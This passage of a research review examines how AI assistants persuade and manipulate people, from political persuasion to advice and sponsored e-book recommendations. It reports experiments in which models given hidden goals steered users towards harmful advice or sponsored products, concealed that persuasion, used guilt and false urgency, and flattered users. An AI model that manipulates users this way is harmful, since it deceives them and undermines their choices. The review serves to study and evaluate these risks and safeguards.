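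Cost estimates support Simon's argument. He cites a paper by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That difference could decide a close election, but the saving is modest given that language models write arguments almost for free, presumably because campaigns still have to pay to reach people. If two thirds of the effect disappears within a month, as Rand reports for the United States, few of the voters persuaded in September will still be persuaded in November.

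The evidence also supports the other half of the argument, that prior views limit persuasion. Americans moved much less on Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles did on their own candidates, and the Italians in the Talk2AI study mostly kept their original positions. But prior views don't prevent persuasion altogether. In the British experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was largest among people who were sceptical at the start.

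The attention argument is much weaker for assistants that people already use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job will probably read the answer. About three quarters of the conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance are about health, careers, relationships or money, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. Some of those users said they couldn't afford professional help. The estimate of $48 to $75 doesn't apply here, because reaching one more person costs the company that runs the assistant almost nothing.

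People with such questions may also have no firm view to defend, since they often ask because they are undecided. Participants in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories were undecided too. This removes much of Simon's second obstacle as well as the first.

The evidence is mixed on whether an assistant that has people's attention also changes their minds when nobody has told it to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade, and the direction depended on the stance the model took. In a randomized trial described in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), people who reflected on their careers with a GPT-4o assistant ended up less committed to their career plans than people who wrote in a journal, which could be a good result for someone with a poor plan. By contrast, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025)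 reports that the opinions of 266 people barely moved when they discussed controversial topics with a chatbot or read static statements.

An assistant also talks to the same person repeatedly, which could renew an effect before it fades. Using a sycophantic assistant for three weeks changed how well people felt it understood them, but no experiment covered here has had a model argue for the same position over weeks and compared the result with a control group. We therefore can't tell from the results of single conversations whether regular use would produce a larger lasting change or whether people would stop listening.

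## Manipulation by deployed assistants, and what limits it

An assistant with a hidden goal can change what people believe and what they choose, often without their noticing. In one experiment, assistants with a harmful hidden goal moved people's beliefs about 9 points further than neutral assistants did. In another, more than half of shoppers chose a sponsored book even though they had read a warning and could see a "Sponsored" label. Telling a model not to deceive anyone is only a partial safeguard, because it can still choose which true things to say. European law prohibits some manipulation, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

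### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, while rational persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) add that rational persuaders are open about their goal and leave people time to reflect. A manipulator might misstate the facts or exploit a habit of thought, for example by inventing a deadline to rush someone's decision.

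True statements can also mislead, and the definition is hardest to apply to those that do. Suppose two novels have good reviews and slow openings, and a shop's AI assistant has instructions to promote the first. It tells a customer that the first novel won a prize and that some readers found the second slow to start. Both statements are true and easy to check, but together they suggest that only the second has a slow opening.

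A publisher's sales representative might say exactly the same things, but most customers would allow for the representative's interest in making a sale. They have no reason to suspect such an interest in an assistant that seems impartial. The hidden goal is the best reason to call this manipulation, because it stops people from asking what the assistant left out. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a false statement would disagree.

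Definitions of harmful manipulation also differ on whether the person has to end up worse off. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's public summary of the research, defines it as tricking people into harmful choices. Akbulut's team treats every attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself, even if it fails or the person ends up with a novel they enjoy, and counts bad outcomes separately. The difference matters because developers can look for attempts before they release a model, but they can't observe most outcomes until people use it.

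### Where the influence comes from

Manipulation can come from the business that operates the assistant. The business usually gives the model instructions that users never see, and these can include directions to promote certain products or keep people in the conversation.

A malicious user can instead use a model to manipulate other people, for instance by having it write messages for a fraud or a political campaign. The recipients may not know that a model wrote them. The undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview showed that this is practical, although researchers ran them.

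Training can also reward influence that nobody planned, such as when users rate agreeable answers more highly and the model learns to flatter them. The model then has no instruction to refuse and the company has no sponsor to disclose, so someone has to find the problem by testing.

### Advice with a hidden incentive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an operator's hidden goal in conversations about everyday problems. Each of the 1,035 British and American participants picked a question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

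Some assistants had a harmful goal, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, encouraging overwork, extracting private details or promoting paid products. Such an assistant might present itself to a lonely user as their only source of support. Other assistants had a prosocial version of the same goal, such as encouraging that user to seek support from people they knew. The researchers told both kinds to hide their goal and offered them tactics such as guilt, flattery and appeals to authority. Neutral assistants gave balanced advice. Half the assistants in each group also had a profile of the user.

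| Assistant's goal | Change in rating, with a profile | Change in rating, without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +10.38 | +9.70 |
| Prosocial | −0.36 | −2.77 |
| None | −0.50 | +3.45 |

Averaged over both columns, ratings rose by about 10.0 points when the assistant had a harmful goal and by 1.4 when it was neutral, a difference of 8.6 points. The profile made no detectable difference, as in most of the political experiments.

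The paper presents the prosocial figures as movement towards the assistant's goal, which would mean that these assistants had no effect or slightly backfired. But it also reports that all the assistants with a hidden goal moved people 5.83 points towards it on average. With groups of similar size, the figures in the table come close to that average only if the minus signs are reversed:

(10.38 + 9.70 + 0.36 + 2.77) / 4 = 5.80

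The prosocial figures therefore appear to be raw changes in the rating, where a fall is movement in the intended direction. If so, the prosocial assistants were slightly effective, and the harmful ones were still much more effective.

This doesn't mean that models argue better for bad advice, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, many people already agreed with the prosocial position and could move only a little further towards it. The experiment also combined a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, so it can't show how much the tactics added. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research by Sahand Sabour and others in which a hidden goal alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological strategies.

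### Whether a model can spot the shift

If a model could read a conversation and predict how far the user's belief had moved, a company could use it to look for manipulation. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcript, the statement the person had rated and their first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at best about a fifth of the variation between people (0.46² = 0.21). Adding the person's background and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions.

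The models erred in both directions when predicting how far beliefs would move, although according to the abstract they underestimate it. The average rating rose by 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2.0 points and DeepSeek V3.1 predicted 3.2, while Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

Predictions for individuals were poor. GPT-4o's were the most accurate, but they were still off by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. A monitor like this might help compare thousands of conversations from two versions of a product, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an assistant had manipulated a particular person.

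### Sponsored recommendations

Salvi and colleagues tested a commercial motive in an experiment on e-book shopping. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but because of a logistical problem the researchers later paid them its price instead.

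One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each person named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

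| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

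Moving from a search page to a chat made no clear difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade. When they also told it to hide that it was persuading, it persuaded fewer people, but still far more than neutral descriptions did, and very few people could tell which books it had promoted.

Most people who missed the promotion had not noticed any bias at all. With the openly persuasive model, 22.3% reported some bias, and the books they named were usually the right ones:

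22.3% × 80.1% = 17.9%

After the shopping task, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% in each group kept it, with no clear differences between versions of the shop. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded shoppers really wanted their books. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much about their choice. Someone choosing a laptop or a pension may be harder to steer.

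When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions, with no clear fall for the search page. A few shoppers evidently minded how the model had influenced them, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

The models' methods were similar to those in the example of the two novels. They wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, praised it warmly, and described the alternatives flatly or with caveats. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did. But this is a correlation, because the models chose their own methods, and the effect of praise was hard to measure because nearly every sponsored book got it. Outright invention was only about 3 percentage points more common in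 descriptions of sponsored books.

### Instructions to be accurate

Instructing GPT-4o to stay truthful more than halved its ability to promote conspiracy theories, which are hard to defend honestly. The same instruction would probably have less effect on a shopping assistant promoting a sponsored novel, because it is easy to recommend a novel without saying anything false.

In the DeepMind study, researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or promoting a risky investment fund. In one version, they told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal without inventing information or deceiving the participant.

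In conversations about policy, the two versions had similar effects on people's opinions and on their willingness to sign a petition. In conversations about investment, they were about equally good at reversing people's preferences and getting them to stake their own bonus money, but the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had. It was also better at changing people's minds about food supplements. Banning deception therefore had some effect, but most of the influence remained in the conversations about policy and investment.

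The version told not to deceive still used some manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues had a model check replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the manipulative version and in 8.8% from the version told not to deceive. A model can follow that instruction and still use true statements to frighten someone or make them feel guilty.

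### Refusal

A model can also refuse to manipulate people. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually declined or argued against the theories, so refusal can work when the request is plainly harmful.

The same model was one of the five in the bookshop study, where Salvi and colleagues found no clear differences between models in how often people chose sponsored books. Each version of the chat had only about 80 people per model, too few to detect moderate differences, but a model that regularly refused would have stood out. The model probably complied because promoting a book looks like, and often is, ordinary business.

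The models also hid the promotion, which is harder to defend. A developer could train a model to follow an instruction to recommend certain books but refuse one to keep customers from noticing. Unlike a rule against all persuasion, this would still allow honest selling. But an operator could get around it by stating only the goal, since Gemini used some manipulative tactics even without being asked.

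Refusals offer the least protection when people run their own models. They can retrain an open model to comply or choose one that already does, and even a small model can be persuasive with help from a stronger one.

### Disclosing who benefits

In the bookshop, warning people beforehand and labelling each sponsored book reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Disclosing a sponsor should still help more than disclosing that an AI wrote the text, because it tells people about a motive.

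The true effect could be larger than that, since the 95% interval calculated from the paper's standard errors runs from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of 1.1. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two versions. They ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. Even a reduction of 12.5 points would leave nearly half of the shoppers choosing a sponsored book.

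The label may have been too vague, because it told people that someone had paid to promote a book but not that the model had played down the other books. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias had a clearer effect, perhaps because it gave people a reason to doubt the arguments themselves. A shop could similarly state that its assistant has instructions to make sponsored books sound better, though nobody tried this in the experiment.

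Limiting what the operator may do looks more promising. When the chat put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. A rule that allowed paid placement but not paid persuasion would therefore have removed most of the effect:

61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 percentage points

Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest separating the part of the system that recommends products from the part that earns money by promoting them. They also suggest independent audits of operators' hidden instructions. An auditor would need access to those instructions, since few shoppers noticed anything wrong.

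### Training users

Since most shoppers missed the bias, training would have to teach people to notice it. In the bookshop, a useful sign would have been that the assistant described one option at length and gave every other option a caveat. People could also ask the assistant for the best case for something it hadn't recommended. These habits take little effort, but the experiment didn't test them.

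People can also learn from experience, as they did in Liu and colleagues' quiz, but only when they know some of the answers. A shopper who hasn't read either book, for example, can't tell which description is unfair.

People can also notice influence without resisting it, as the investors did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. In the bookshop, the warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but barely changed what people chose. Some may have noticed the influence and decided that the advice was good anyway, which is reasonable if the reasons for it are sound.

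### Tests before release

Developers can test for manipulation before they release a model. The DeepMind study, the most detailed example here, included nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The tasks covered policy, investment and food supplements, and people could act on their views by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The control group read cards that argued for one side, so the study measured the effect of a conversation with Gemini relative to reading one-sided text.

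The results show that a developer can't rely on counting manipulative tactics to measure a model's influence. The version told to manipulate used them more than three times as often but was usually no more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's position, and attacks on other groups with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. Still, a developer who tracked only fear and guilt could easily misjudge how much a model changes people's minds.

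Success in one area also didn't predict success in another. Gemini was most effective on investment and least effective on supplements, where people found it repetitive. It may have been more cautious about health, but the cards in that task were also unusually persuasive, so the model had less to add. Results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States. A company would therefore have to test each important use in each large market, which would require thousands of participants.

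Even a thorough test covers only the instructions the developer thought of. The operator of a shop writes its own instructions and may change them after release. A developer can also omit a problem from its tests, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

### What developers' policies cover

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, when that misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

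A company representative told Axios that DeepMind had developed new evaluations for this risk, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March 2026, King still described the threshold as exploratory and said the evaluations had become the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

The threshold is high enough that a shopping assistant that steers people towards sponsored novels would fall well below it. So would one that flatters its users, because nobody is misusing the assistant. A policy written for catastrophes can leave everyday manipulation to other rules, such as consumer law or a company's terms for operators. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related risks in documents they publish alongside their models.

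### Deliberation as a standard for good influence

Testing for unintended influence is also difficult because a model that explains a policy well will change some people's minds, and so will a model with a political slant. To tell the two apart, a tester needs some idea of how opinions ought to change.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls. In these polls, randomly selected citizens answer policy questions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts with opposing views. Then they answer the same questions again. The change in their answers shows how opinion moves when people have the time and information to think an issue through.

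The benchmark compares how people's views change after deliberation with how they change after a conversation with a model. Suppose support for a carbon tax rises by 0.8 points on a 10-point scale after deliberation. If support also rises after people discuss the tax with a model, that counts in the model's favour. If it falls, someone should find out why, especially if the company benefits. People who disagree about the tax can accept this test if they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change minds.

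Hewitt and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 proposals from four earlier polls. They didn't instruct the models to persuade, and they had a control group talk with the models about travel. On average, conversations about the proposals moved opinions in the same direction as deliberation had. The control group showed no such pattern, so chatting with a model wasn't enough to produce it. The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some of them much more than others.

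However, the conversations left the gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, while deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale. One possible reason is that models agree with users more than a political opponent would, but the experiment didn't test this.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that the standard is itself a value choice. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material. The idea that good opinions come from discussion among equals belongs to a Western liberal tradition, and all the participants were American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And a model might have information that the deliberating citizens didn't, in which case it would be wrong to penalise it for moving people in the opposite direction from the deliberation.

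Any other standard would also involve a value choice, unless the question has a known answer. Using deliberation at least makes that choice open, so people can argue about it. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark measures what opinions people end up with, while manipulation concerns how they were led to them. A model that lied to people would score well if its lies led them to the conclusion that deliberation had favoured. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that models may change minds by quite different means, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark. It is best used to flag possible political bias, alongside checks on whether the model's claims are true and fairly chosen.

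It also can't help with most personal advice, because there is no deliberative poll on whether someone should leave their partner, and the right answer depends on facts only they know.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and exploiting people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

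The technique breaks the law only if it also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, it must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, in which an attempt to manipulate is harmful whether or not it succeeds. They say that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

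This leaves out a lot, including the bookshop case. The hidden persuasion there was deceptive and changed what people chose, but buying a slightly less suitable novel is hardly a significant harm. The same technique might qualify if it steered people into a ruinous loan. Small losses to millions of people can add up to a large one, but it would be harder to show that any one person had suffered significant harm.

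It would also be difficult to show that a particular customer would have decided differently. With the openly persuasive model, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, and 26.8% did so when the chat only placed those books first. If persuasion never put anyone off a sponsored book, the share of its buyers who chose one because of the persuasion was

(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 = 56%

The persuasion is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have made the difference for any one of them. An experiment can establish the effect on the whole group, but a single customer's complaint usually can't.

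The law is even harder to apply to unintended influence. Article 5 covers techniques that distort behaviour, whether or not that is their objective, so lack of intent alone doesn't exempt a company. But a model that learned to flatter from users' ratings is hard to call "purposefully manipulative", and its praise may contain no false statement. The measured effects on each person can also be small, as in the three-week study of sycophantic assistants. To detect them, a regulator would have to compare two versions of the assistant on hundreds of people, and usually only the developer has both versions.
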